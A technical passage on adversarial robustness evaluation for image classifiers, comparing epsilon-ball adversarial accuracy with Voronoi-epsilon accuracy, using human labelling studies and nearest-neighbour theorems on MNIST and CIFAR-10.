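The first two percentages depend on how much rater agreement is required for a new label. The 2019 paper also reports that at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 l0 images and 14 of the 100 l-infinity images. The higher figures probably count any image for which a new label got the most votes. The 2020 paper attributes the 55% to the 70% threshold, but its counts of changed, unchanged and undecided images then add up to 107. The result for hand-made images at 0.4 is less ambiguous because the text explicitly states that it uses the 70% threshold.

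People were nearly unanimous on the unaltered digits, so the perturbations did cause the relabelling. The percentages are low estimates of how many digits can change class, because a better attack could only find more such perturbations. A classifier that agreed with people on the hand-made images at 0.4 would reject the original label on 44 of the 50, so its SAA on those examples could be at most 12%.

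Networks with high SAA did the opposite. Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm altered at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made images it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The certificate is mathematically correct, but the label it guarantees is often no longer correct for the altered image.

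Tramèr and colleagues compared networks on only the images that people had relabelled. At 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% of the 37 images, while the Binary-ABS network, which relies on rounded pixels, agreed on 8%. At 0.3, an undefended network agreed on 33% of the 21 images, and one adversarially trained at that radius agreed on none. These samples are small, and in the 2019 study the undefended network had also scored zero at 0.3. A series of networks trained with radii from 0 to 0.4 gives better evidence that robustness training plays a part, since agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

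MNIST is an unusual data set, and for photographs the early evidence came from radii larger than the customary ones. Tramèr and colleagues cite Sharif and colleagues (2018), who found that perturbations of 25/255 reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and Co and colleagues (2018), who used perturbations of 16/255 to make a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. The CIFAR-10 result shows that the two tests can disagree, because balls of radius 25/255 do not overlap on CIFAR-10 but do contain images that people assign to another class.

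### Attack images that people also mislabel

The evidence at 8/255 comes from the group that trained the current leader on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images and fitted the loss under attack to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

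where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ does not. For artificial images as good as real ones, the fit gives $E = 0.48$. A second regression converts loss into accuracy under attack, and at this loss it gives $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48$, or about 90%. Their alternative formula has $E = 0.52$, which by the same conversion would put the ceiling nearer 87%. Since the best network reached only about 74%, either figure is a long extrapolation.

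Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the attack images themselves could explain such a ceiling, using the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it got about 632 of these wrong even without an attack. Three people labelled the attacked and clean versions and rated their confidence. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions and was right on 44% of them.

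On average, each person mislabelled about 950 of the attacked images, or 36%. If people made no mistakes on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling law. But they also mislabelled some of the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images. If that means percentage points, they got about 11% of the clean ones wrong, so roughly a third of the human error was present before the attack.

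Bartoldson and colleagues use a stricter count to allow for lucky guesses and disagreement. They call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. This rule makes 727 images invalid, which is 28% of the network's failures and 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images (about 280, or 3% of the test set), a majority of the people made the same mistake as the network, so the attack seems to have produced a recognizable picture of another class. Most of the rest show nothing clear and may have no right answer.

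All three people belonged to the research team and knew they were looking at attacked images. The study is therefore good evidence that invalid images exist at 8/255, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. The attack was also designed to fool the network, not people, so a search for class-changing perturbations would probably find more. The match between the two 90% figures may be a coincidence, because each depends heavily on its assumptions.

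Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated score for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose this as a revised benchmark. It would have to be used with care, because all 727 images come from one network's failures, and removing them can only raise that network's score. An attack on another network would produce different images, which someone would have to judge.

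The problem probably grows as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on ordinary networks affected people mainly when they had very little time to look. This may explain why Salvatore and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans. Their claim is fair as a general description of undefended networks, but it overlooks the invalid images that attacks on the best robust networks produce.

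Later work has added little evidence on how common these images are. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also argues that a change of 8/255 can alter the perceived class. It reports that an audience shown two attacked images and a short list of classes consistently chose the network's wrong answers. Two images are too few to establish a rate, and a short list makes agreement more likely. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a much larger survey, of 330 people, with 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image. But the survey asked whether people could tell that an image had been altered, and someone who notices a change may still see the original class. A repeat of Bartoldson and colleagues' study with outside raters and several networks would be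 more useful.

### The case for keeping the ball

Despite these problems, the ball has advantages that any replacement would have to match. It sets a limit on the attacker that anyone can check. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a language model receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered versions within the stated bound, using any method. Scoring requires only checking the bound and counting the correct labels, so nobody has to judge what the images show.

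Such checks have caught mistakes. According to *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, an attack that seemed to reduce one defence to near-zero accuracy used perturbations well over the limit. In a preliminary test at 8/255, the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. As Kim and colleagues point out, a real attacker need not stay within the evaluator's radius, but the same is true of any region an evaluator might choose.

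The ball is also convenient for certification, because a verifier needs only the image, the distance and the radius. For l-infinity, the region is just an interval for each pixel. The 87% certificate on MNIST shows that a proof about a ball can mean less than it appears to, but a smaller radius would have made the certificate more meaningful without a new kind of region.

Epsilon-balls also make papers easier to compare, because an example's ball does not depend on the rest of the data set or on the network. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which limits the sum of all pixel changes, verifies numerically that perturbations stay within budget and runs every attack on a given network against the same images. Jacobsen and colleagues object to treating robustness within such balls as robustness in general, but still call it a useful benchmark.

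The most fundamental difficulty for any alternative is that defining regions in which the true class never changes may be as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for distances. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would need only one labelled example of each class to classify every image correctly. Nobody has such a distance for photographs, and pixel distances clearly don't qualify. The argument also applies to Voronoi cells computed from pixel distances, whose edges need not fall where the true class changes.

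### Which failure occurs where

The table sets out what the evidence shows for each data set and radius.

| Data set and radius | Overlap | Change of true class inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | None | Not shown |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | None | About a fifth to a quarter of the digits tried |
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.4 | Closest pair of training images | 37% by algorithm, 88% by hand |
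| MNIST, l2 2 | At least three pairs of training images | Not tested |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | None | About 3% of test images, with another 4% unclear |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SVHN, l-infinity 8/255 | Only mislabelled duplicates or noisy images | Not tested |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | None in Restricted ImageNet, apart from duplicates or noisy images | Not shown below 16/255 |

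The l2 entry for MNIST combines two sources. Kim and Malde show three pairs of training digits with different labels that are 2.4 to 3.1 apart. One of the networks in Tramèr and colleagues' comparison was adversarially trained at radius 2, and at that radius the balls around any two images less than 4 apart overlap. The digits in each pair look alike, so the problem may lie as much in the labels as in the radius. For CIFAR-10 under l2, Yang and colleagues' measurements do not rule out overlap. The l2 distance between two images is never smaller than their l-infinity distance, but this guarantees that images with different labels are only 0.212 apart in l2, and balls of radius 0.5 meet when their centers are up to 1 apart.

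Most published comparisons use CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the documented failure is therefore the invalid image. Voronoi cells cannot correct this failure. No ball at this radius reaches the cell of a differently labelled image, so VAA has no overlap between classes to remove. Such overlap can make VAA differ from SAA only at larger radii or on data whose classes are closer together.

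## The Voronoi-epsilon measure

Kim and colleagues remove the conflict between overlapping balls by assigning each point to its nearest data point. The adversary may still move an example $x$ by up to ε, but only to points that are closer to $x$ than to any other data point:

$$R_{\mathrm{Vor}}(\epsilon; x) = \mathrm{Vor}(x) \cap \mathbb{B}(x,\epsilon).$$

Voronoi-epsilon adversarial accuracy (VAA) is adversarial accuracy with this region in place of the ball. The average runs over the same finite data set $X$ that determines the cells. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already confined an adversary to Voronoi cells, but for training and without a ball.

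In the doctoral thesis *On the Significance of Distance in Machine Learning*, Kim claims only that overlap could be one reason for the tradeoff between accuracy and SAA. This claim fits the measured distances between classes better than the paper's claim that the tradeoff is inherent in the definition.

### One label for each point

The cells of two distinct data points $x$ and $z$ are disjoint, because a point in both would have to be strictly closer to $x$ than to $z$ and strictly closer to $z$ than to $x$. The regions are parts of the cells, so they are disjoint too. Each data point lies in its own cell and therefore in no other data point's region, so the adversary can never use a data point from one class as an attack on a data point from another.

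Although VAA cuts the balls back, it covers the same points as SAA at a given radius, apart from ties. A point within ε of some data point is also within ε of its nearest data point, and it belongs to that data point's region unless two data points tie for nearest. SAA may require the classifier's output at a point to match the labels of several examples at once, while VAA requires it to match the label of only one.

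In the example with the two cats and the dog in the plane, the point (2.05, 0) lies in the balls of both the dog and the first cat when ε = 2.1. It is closer to the dog, so VAA requires only the dog's label there. At this radius, the 1-NN classifier has an SAA of one third but a VAA of 100%.

Every region is contained in the ball and contains $x$ itself, so for any classifier

SAA ≤ VAA ≤ clean accuracy.

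VAA also never rises as ε grows, for the same reason as SAA.

In the 2023 version of the paper, the loss depends only on the label that the classifier gives, and every wrong label must have a higher loss than every right one. This added condition ensures that if any point in the region is misclassified, the point with the highest loss is too, which cross-entropy does not guarantee. With finitely many classes, the loss takes only finitely many values, so it has a maximum even though the cells do not include their edges.

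### Small radii

Let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest distance between any two data points, whatever their classes. Kim and colleagues show that VAA equals SAA whenever ε is less than half of $d_{\min}$. Take any point $x'$ in the ball around $x$ and any other data point $z$. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most the distance from $x$ to $x'$ plus the distance from $x'$ to $z$. Rearranging this gives

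$$d(z,x') \;\ge\; d(x,z) - d(x,x') \;\ge\; d_{\min} - \epsilon \;>\; \epsilon \;\ge\; d(x,x').$$

So $x'$ is closer to $x$ than to $z$. Since this is true for every $z$, the whole ball lies inside the cell. The two measures then have the same regions and give every classifier the same score.

The inequality has to be strict. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, ε = 0.5 is exactly half the smallest distance, so some of the balls touch. VAA excludes the three points where they touch, (1.5, 1), (1.5, −1) and (2, −1.5), because each is equally far from two data points.

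The more important restriction is that $d_{\min}$ includes pairs of the same class, so it can be much smaller than the separation between classes. Suppose there are examples of class A at 0 and 0.2 and one of class B at 3, and a classifier is correct everywhere except between 0.5 and 0.6, where it predicts B instead of A. It switches correctly from A to B at 1.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 3. At ε = 0.55, the balls around both A's reach the error, so SAA is one third. VAA is two thirds, because the error lies in the cell of the A at 0.2 and counts only against that example. VAA is therefore higher than SAA even though the balls of different classes are far apart. A data set with many near-duplicates could show such differences at quite small radii.

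Kim and colleagues infer from the equality that many defences built for small radii unintentionally train networks to agree with the 1-NN classifier near the data. This is correct, but it is a weak statement about those networks, because where the balls of different classes are well apart, any classifier that is correct throughout them agrees with the 1-NN classifier there, whatever it does elsewhere.

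### The nearest-neighbour theorem

SAA at a very large radius is useless, since it is zero for any classifier that uses more than one label. VAA has no such problem, so Kim and colleagues let the radius grow without bound and define global Voronoi-epsilon robustness as

$$a_{\mathrm{global}} = \lim_{\epsilon \to \infty} a_{\mathrm{Vor}}(\epsilon),$$

where $a_{\mathrm{Vor}}(\epsilon)$ is VAA at radius ε. The limit exists because VAA never rises and cannot fall below zero. It equals the share of data points whose entire cell has the right label, since an error anywhere in a cell is at some finite distance from the data point and counts once ε reaches it.

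Their main theorem is that the 1-NN classifier built from $X$ has the highest possible global robustness on $X$, and that any other classifier with the same score agrees with it everywhere except on the boundaries between cells.

For the first part, let $x'$ be a point in the region of $x$ at any radius. Since $x'$ lies in the cell of $x$, its only nearest data point is $x$, and the 1-NN classifier gives it the label $c_x$. The classifier is therefore correct throughout every region, so its VAA is 1 at every radius. Its global robustness is then also 1, the highest value an average of zeros and ones can take.

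For the second part, let $f$ be any classifier whose global robustness is 1. VAA never increases with the radius, so if the VAA of $f$ were below 1 at some radius, its limit would also be below 1. Its VAA is therefore 1 at every radius. Since VAA is an average of finitely many zeros and ones, every term must be 1. So $f$ gives the label $c_x$ throughout the region of every data point $x$, at every radius.

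We still have to show that the regions reach every point off the boundaries. Any such point $x'$ lies in the cell of some data point $x$. If we set ε equal to $d(x,x')$, then $x'$ also lies in the region of $x$. So $f(x') = c_x$, which is also the 1-NN classifier's output.

The boundaries are usually negligible. Kim and colleagues note that for $l_p$ distances with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, which include l2, a data point will almost never fall on one in practice. This doesn't cover l-infinity, the distance that most robustness research uses, where ties can fill whole areas. For example, if two data points are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the point (0.5, 5) is at l-infinity distance 5 from both, because the vertical difference is the largest for each. Every point near it is also equidistant from both. The tied points fill a wedge above the two data points and another below. They belong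 to neither cell, so VAA never tests them, and the theorem doesn't constrain a classifier there. This matters only at large radii, since balls with a radius below half of $d_{\min}$ contain no ties.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires a finite data set in which every data point has exactly one class. Two copies of an image with different labels, like the pair among the SVHN training images, violate the second condition. Kim and Malde list other ways it can fail. An image may not contain enough information to determine its class, noise may have erased that information, or an annotator may have had to choose one label for something ambiguous.

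The theorem also does not cover new data. The 1-NN classifier built from the examples at 0, 1, 4 and 9 labels the point 5.5 as B. If a test set contains an A at 5.5, this classifier fails on it at every radius, including zero. The classifier with a perfect score on a test set is the 1-NN classifier built from the test examples and their labels, which are not available during training. Kim and Malde describe the goal as finding a training method that uses only training data but produces a classifier that behaves like the test set's 1-NN classifier.

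VAA needs only a data set and a distance. Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one, because nobody has to train or choose a reference classifier to supply the true label at perturbed points. But by their theorem, a perfect score means agreement with the 1-NN classifier, so that classifier is in effect the reference. Whether this is reasonable depends on the distance. Kim and Malde plot the 1-NN boundaries of one small data set under l1, l2 and l-infinity, and all three are different. They conclude that human-like robustness would first require a distance that captures the many ways an image can change.

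### The four points on a line

The cell boundaries between the A at 0, the B at 1, the B at 4 and the A at 9 are the midpoints 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5. At ε = 1, the region of the A at 0 runs from −1 to 0.5, and the region of the B at 1 runs from 0.5 to 2. The regions of the other two examples are their full balls, from 3 to 5 and from 8 to 10.

The 1-NN classifier is correct throughout all four regions, so its VAA is 100%. The classifier with a single switch at 6.5 still mislabels the A at 0 but is correct throughout the other three regions, so its VAA is 75%. SAA ranks these two classifiers in the opposite order. The table also includes the other two classifiers discussed earlier for these points.

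| Label switches at | SAA, ε = 0.4 | SAA, ε = 1 | VAA, ε = 0.4 | VAA, ε = 1 | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 6.5 (1-NN) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6.5 only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.1 and 6.5 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 and 8.4 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

The last column separates the 1-NN classifier from the other three but gives those three the same score, although their faults are very different. One mislabels a clean example, one changes its prediction after a move of 0.1, and one is correct until the adversary has moved the A at 9 by 0.6. An example counts as wrong if there is an error anywhere in its cell, however small or distant the error is. A classifier that matched the 1-NN classifier on 99% of every cell could therefore still have a global robustness of zero. VAA at several radii is more informative because it shows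 how far from the data the errors begin.

It is also worth asking whether the 1-NN classifier deserves to win here. Its advantage over the single switch comes entirely from the A at 0, and that example might be noise. Kim and Malde work out what the best classifier would be if each data point were a true position plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Each class then gets a score at a point $t$,

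$$s_c(t) = p(c)\;\frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|t-x\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $X_c$ contains the data points of class $c$ and $p(c)$ is the class's prior probability. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. For σ near zero it is close to the 1-NN classifier. As σ grows, its boundaries become smoother, and it may give up some of the data points.

The following scores are for $t = 0$ in the four-point example, with equal priors and without the common factor $p(c)$. At σ = 1, class A scores 0.50 and class B 0.30, so the label at 0 is still A. At σ = 3, A scores 0.51, but B rises to 0.68 because both B points are now close relative to the noise. The noise-aware classifier then mislabels the A at 0, as the single switch does. VAA's ranking is therefore right if the positions and labels are reliable, but doubtful if the noise is larger than the gap between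 the classes.

### Genuine adversarial accuracy

Kim and Malde's paper, dated May 2020, contains the first version of the measure under the name genuine adversarial accuracy. Its main form uses exact distances. At radius ε, the adversary has to move an example by exactly ε, to a point whose only nearest data point is that example. In the notation used above, the region is

$$R_{\mathrm{exact}}(\epsilon; x) = \mathrm{Vor}(x) \cap \{x' : d(x,x') = \epsilon\}.$$

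Kim and Malde obtain this region by discarding every point that is less than ε from any data point, because a smaller radius has already covered it. The average excludes any example with no points left. As ε grows from zero, the regions move outward through each cell in thin shells. Kim and Malde's first theorem is that each point in the space counts for only one example at only one radius. Their second theorem is a precursor to the 1-NN result.

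They illustrate the measure with the edge, wrap-around and midpoint classifiers on data whose two classes fill the intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2. The wrap-around and midpoint classifiers have the same SAA at every radius.

Requiring the adversary to move exactly ε, without any Voronoi limit, makes matters worse, because the wrap-around classifier then looks more robust than the midpoint classifier. Both classifiers' scores fall to zero at ε = 2. But at ε = 5 the adversary starts to push examples of the right-hand class past −4, into the wrap-around classifier's odd extra region, where they get their original label again. That classifier's score climbs to 50% at ε = 6 and stays there, while the midpoint classifier's remains at zero.

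Genuine adversarial accuracy removes this effect. An example in the interior of an interval has neighbours arbitrarily close on both sides, so its cell contains only the example itself. Only the four endpoints have larger cells. For ε between 0 and 1, the points to check are −2 − ε, −1 + ε, 1 − ε and 2 + ε. The two inner points meet at the boundary at 0 when ε = 1, and from then on only −2 − ε and 2 + ε remain.

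| Classifier | ε between 0 and 1 | ε from 1 to 2 | ε above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge (switches at 1) | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrap-around (switches at −4 and 0) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Midpoint (switches at 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The edge classifier is wrong at 1 − ε, one of four points, until that point is no longer counted. The wrap-around classifier is wrong at −2 − ε once this is below −4, and by then only two points are left. The midpoint classifier is always right, so it is the most robust by this measure, again assuming that points below −4 belong to the nearest class.

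The edge classifier's score rises with ε, which can never happen with SAA or VAA. Interpreting an exact-distance score therefore requires the whole curve, because the value at ε = 1.5 alone would not reveal a problem with any of the three classifiers.

The paper's formal definition of the boundary also mistakenly includes every point equally far from any two data points, even if they aren't the nearest two. In the four-point example, this would exclude 4.5 as a boundary point because it is midway between the A's at 0 and 9, although it lies in the cell of the B at 4. Kim and Malde's calculations use the nearest pair, and the 2023 paper defines the boundary as the points that lie in no cell.

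In the supplement, Kim and Malde add a maximum-distance form, in which the adversary may move an example by any amount up to ε within its cell. This is the region later used in VAA. A point can now count at more than one radius, but the 1-NN result still holds. They recommend this form for practical use because a shell can consist of separate pieces, which are awkward to search with PGD, whereas the overlap of a ball and a cell is a single convex piece.

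The cells are convex under l2, but as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out, this need not be so under other $l_p$ distances. The overlap is still in one piece under any norm. If $x'$ is in the cell of $x$ and $y$ is on the straight line between them, then for any other data point $z$

$$d(x,y) = d(x,x') - d(y,x') < d(z,x') - d(y,x') \le d(z,y),$$

so $y$ is in the cell as well. The adversary can therefore always reach $x'$ by moving straight out from $x$.

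The maximum-distance form does not work well for classes that fill whole intervals. If the average runs over all the examples, the four endpoints have probability zero, so all three classifiers would score 100% at every radius. The finite data set in the later paper avoids this. Suppose one class has data points at −2, −1.5 and −1, and the other has them at 1, 1.5 and 2. The midpoint classifier has a VAA of 100% at every radius. The edge classifier has 83% at every positive radius, because it fails only on the example at 1. The wrap-around classifier has 100% up to ε = 2 and 83% after that, because it fails only on the example at −2. This is the ranking Kim and Malde wanted, although the penalties would shrink if each class had more points.

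### Ignoring points of the same class

An example's Voronoi cell is bounded by neighbours from every class, including the example's own. The first cat's cell ends halfway to the second cat, although nothing suggests that the class changes there. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks with Voronoi cells, they left out the boundaries between examples of the same class. For each training example, they used only the ten nearest samples from each other class, because they saw no benefit in keeping the adversary away from points of the same class.

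Using all the data points of other classes gives the other-class Voronoi region:

$$\mathrm{Vor}_{\mathrm{other}}(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') < d(z,x') \text{ for every } z \in X \text{ with } c_z \neq c_x\}.$$

For the first cat, this region is everything to the left of 2. Regions of examples from different classes still cannot overlap, by the same argument as for cells. Regions of examples from the same class often overlap, but this causes no conflict because they require the same label.

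The 1-NN classifier also scores 1 with this region, with or without a ball. The derivation below is not in any of the papers, but it differs from Kim and colleagues' proof in only one step. Let $x'$ be in the other-class region of $x$, and let $z$ be a data point nearest to $x'$. If $z$ had a different class from $x$, then by definition $x'$ would be strictly closer to $x$ than to $z$, so $z$ could not be nearest. Hence $z$ has the class $c_x$, and the 1-NN classifier gives $x'$ that label. If several data points tie for nearest, the argument applies to each of them.

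The uniqueness result also carries over. Suppose all the data points nearest to $x'$ have the same class, and let $x$ be one of them. Every data point of another class is then strictly farther away, so $x'$ is in the other-class region of $x$. Any classifier that scores 1 without a ball must therefore agree with the 1-NN classifier everywhere except where data points of different classes tie for nearest. Ties between data points of the same class are no longer exceptions.

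The choice between the two regions thus does not change which classifier is best, but it affects the scores of the others. In the four-point example, the other-class region of the B at 1 runs from 0.5 to 5, and that of the B at 4 runs from 2 to 6.5. Suppose a classifier agrees with the 1-NN classifier except in a short interval around 3. With Voronoi cells and no distance limit, it fails only on the B at 4 and scores 75%, but with other-class regions it fails on both B's and scores 50%.

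In general, the other-class region contains the Voronoi cell, so if both are cut off at the same ε,

SAA ≤ accuracy with other-class regions ≤ VAA.

The other-class measure equals SAA whenever ε is less than half the separation between classes. The proof uses the same triangle-inequality argument, with $z$ restricted to other classes. Same-class neighbours no longer matter, so the equality extends to larger radii than it does for VAA. For CIFAR-10's training images, half the separation is 27/255 under l-infinity, so the other-class measure is exactly SAA at the usual ε of 8/255. Any gap between SAA and VAA on those images at this radius must come from neighbours with the same label, so the other-class region is better for isolating the effect of conflicting classes.

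Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, raise the same objection to a shared radius and define a similar region for an entire two-class data distribution. Around a point $x$ where the positive class is more likely than not, the region contains everything closer to $x$ than to any point in the distribution where the negative class is at least as likely. The region around a negative point is defined the same way, with the classes swapped. If the classes are equally likely at a point, its region contains only that point, because either label would be arbitrary there.

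Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's counterpart to the 1-NN classifier gives each input the label that is more likely at the nearest point in the distribution. They prove that its adversarial accuracy over these regions equals the clean accuracy of the Bayes classifier, the highest any classifier can have. They also prove that no classifier can keep this accuracy if every region becomes strictly larger, although some regions can grow if others do not. These results allow noisy labels, so the maximum may be below 1, and they apply to new examples from the same distribution. However, defining the regions requires knowing which class is more likely at every point, while Kim and colleagues need only a finite list of labelled examples.

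## Computing the Voronoi measure and what its value depends on

Checking every point of a Voronoi cell is impossible, so computing VAA, like computing SAA, requires an attack, with an extra step to keep the adversary inside the cell. The cell depends on a distance and a set of data points, not on the classifier. Two evaluators who attack the same network at the same radius can get different scores if they choose different distances or data points.

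### An attack inside a cell

Under l2, let $\delta = x' - x$ be the perturbation and $z$ a rival data point. The perturbed point is closer to $x$ than to $z$ when $\|\delta\|^2 < \|\delta - (z-x)\|^2$. Expanding the right-hand side and cancelling $\|\delta\|^2$ gives

$$(z-x)\cdot\delta \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|z-x\|^2,$$

a linear inequality that holds on one half of the space. Working out all the faces and corners of a cell is hopeless for images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, give a cost that grows as $n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ for $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions, and for MNIST that exponent is 392. But an attack needs only the list of inequalities, one for each rival.

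With the 10 nearest samples in each of nine other classes, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's training method, the list has only 90 constraints. It would have 45,000 if every CIFAR-10 training image of another class supplied one. The attack starts at $x$ and takes a gradient step to raise the loss. If the step leads to a perturbation $\tilde\delta$ that violates a constraint, the attack replaces it with the closest one that satisfies them all:

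$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta-\tilde\delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (z_i-x)\cdot\delta \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|z_i-x\|^2,\quad i=1,\dots,90.$$

This is a quadratic program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. The solution often lies on a boundary, which belongs to no cell, so the evaluator has to move it slightly back towards $x$. The attack takes its next gradient step from there.

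VAA also limits the perturbation to ε. Kim and Malde project onto the ball first and then onto the cell. Under l2, the second projection cannot move the point out of the ball, because projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart, and $x$, which is already in the cell, does not move.

The two cats at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the dog at (4, 0) illustrate the procedure. For the first cat, the dog's constraint is $\delta_1 < 2$ and the second cat's is $\delta_2 < 1$. Suppose ε = 2.1 and the gradient steps have reached (2.4, 0.7), which is 2.5 from the first cat. Projecting this point onto the ε-ball scales it to (2.016, 0.588). That is still slightly on the dog's side, so the second projection moves it to (2, 0.588).

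For distances other than l2, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use a simpler rule. Before each step, they check whether it would violate any constraint and, if so, stop updating that example. With steps of length 0.5 in the same direction, the attack on the cat would stop at (1.92, 0.56). Unlike the projected attack, it could not slide along the boundary to look for a higher loss. They report that the rule is fast and works well in training, where a somewhat weak adversary may do little harm. In an evaluation, a weak adversary misses errors, so the measured VAA is too high.

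### What the projections cost

Wang and colleagues solved quadratic programs of the same kind to find the smallest perturbation that changes a 1-NN classifier's label. A commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve one program with 6,000 data points. A 20-step attack on 10,000 test images may need 200,000 projections, which would take 46 days at that speed. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes an earlier attack that solves many such programs as requiring too much computation for real data sets.

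Most constraints have no effect on the answer, and a solver that exploits this is much faster. In 100 of Wang and colleagues' programs on MNIST, an average of about 50 out of 7,600 constraints were binding, meaning that the solution lay exactly on their boundaries. A method that adjusts one constraint at a time finds the binding constraints quickly. Combining this method with tests that discard irrelevant constraints and whole programs in advance reduced the time for all the programs to three seconds.

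These numbers lend some support to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's remark that very few samples contribute to a cell. However, the binding constraints can differ between points, so a fixed list of 90 may leave out some that matter. A missing constraint makes the region too large, and the evaluator may count an error that lies in another example's cell. A nearest-neighbour search over the full data set detects this. If the data point nearest to the attack's result is some $z$ other than $x$, the evaluator can add $z$ to the list and project again.

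The ball also limits which rivals matter. By the triangle inequality, a rival more than 2ε from $x$ is farther from every point in the ball than $x$ is, so including every rival within 2ε gives the exact region. There may be few or no such rivals at small radii, but at large radii they can include most of the data set.

### Bounds from a few neighbours

The 2021 workshop version of the VAA paper, which Kim and Malde wrote with Parviainen, deals with long lists by bounding the region from inside and outside. Let $z_1, z_2, \dots$ be the other data points in order of distance from $x$, and let $H_i$ be the set of points closer to $x$ than to $z_i$. The evaluator keeps the nearest $m$ and calculates $r$, half the distance from $x$ to $z_{m+1}$, the nearest one left out. If ε is less than $r$, the $m$ neighbours give the exact region. Otherwise the two approximations are

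$$R_{\mathrm{in}} = \mathbb{B}(x,\,r-\tau)\cap H_1\cap\dots\cap H_m, \qquad R_{\mathrm{out}} = \mathbb{B}(x,\,\epsilon)\cap H_1\cap\dots\cap H_m,$$

where τ is any small positive number.

The outer region ignores some constraints, so it contains the true region. The inner region also ignores them, but its ball is too small for them to matter. A point less than $r$ from $x$ is more than $r$ from every omitted data point, since those are all at least $2r$ from $x$. A larger region can only lower a classifier's score, so

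SAA ≤ accuracy on outer regions ≤ VAA ≤ accuracy on inner regions.

In the example of the cats and the dog, with $m = 1$, ε = 2.1 and the 1-NN classifier, the first cat's nearest neighbour is the second cat. The omitted dog is 4 away, so $r = 2$. The first cat's outer region leaves out the boundary between it and the dog, so it includes (2.05, 0), which the classifier labels as a dog. For the other two animals, $r$ is about 2.24, which exceeds ε, so their regions are exact. SAA is one third, accuracy on the outer regions is two thirds, and both VAA and accuracy on the inner regions are 100%.

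These inequalities hold for exact accuracies, but an attack gives only an upper bound on accuracy, so attacking the outer regions does not give a lower bound on VAA. Suppose a network's exact accuracy is 60% on the outer regions and its VAA is 65%. An attack that misses some of the errors might give an accuracy of 70% on the outer regions, which is higher than the VAA.

A lower bound on VAA requires a proof that the label stays the same throughout the outer region. Under l2, a verifier that accepts extra linear constraints can provide this proof. An ordinary certificate for the whole ball also suffices, because certified accuracy is at most SAA and therefore at most VAA. But once balls of different classes overlap, no classifier can have such certificates for all its examples, and VAA is supposed to help at those radii.

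Upper bounds are easier to obtain. The share of examples that survive an attack on the inner regions is at least VAA, although this bound may be loose because the inner ball stops growing once ε passes $r$. An evaluator can also get an upper bound by attacking the outer regions and counting only the errors that a nearest-neighbour search places in the example's own cell, since those errors are certain. Kim and Malde call the bounds computed from neighbours approximate, and a lower bound that comes from an attack can only be approximate.

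### Cells under l-infinity

Under l-infinity, the condition for being closer to one data point than to another is no longer a single linear inequality. For example, suppose there are data points at (0, 0) and (8, 4). The cell of (0, 0) contains (3, 4), which is at distance 4 from the first data point and 5 from the second, and (7, −4), which is at distance 7 from the first and 8 from the second. Their midpoint, (5, 0), is outside the cell because it is at distance 5 from the first data point and 4 from the second. The cell is therefore not convex, and its closest point can no longer be found by solving one quadratic program.

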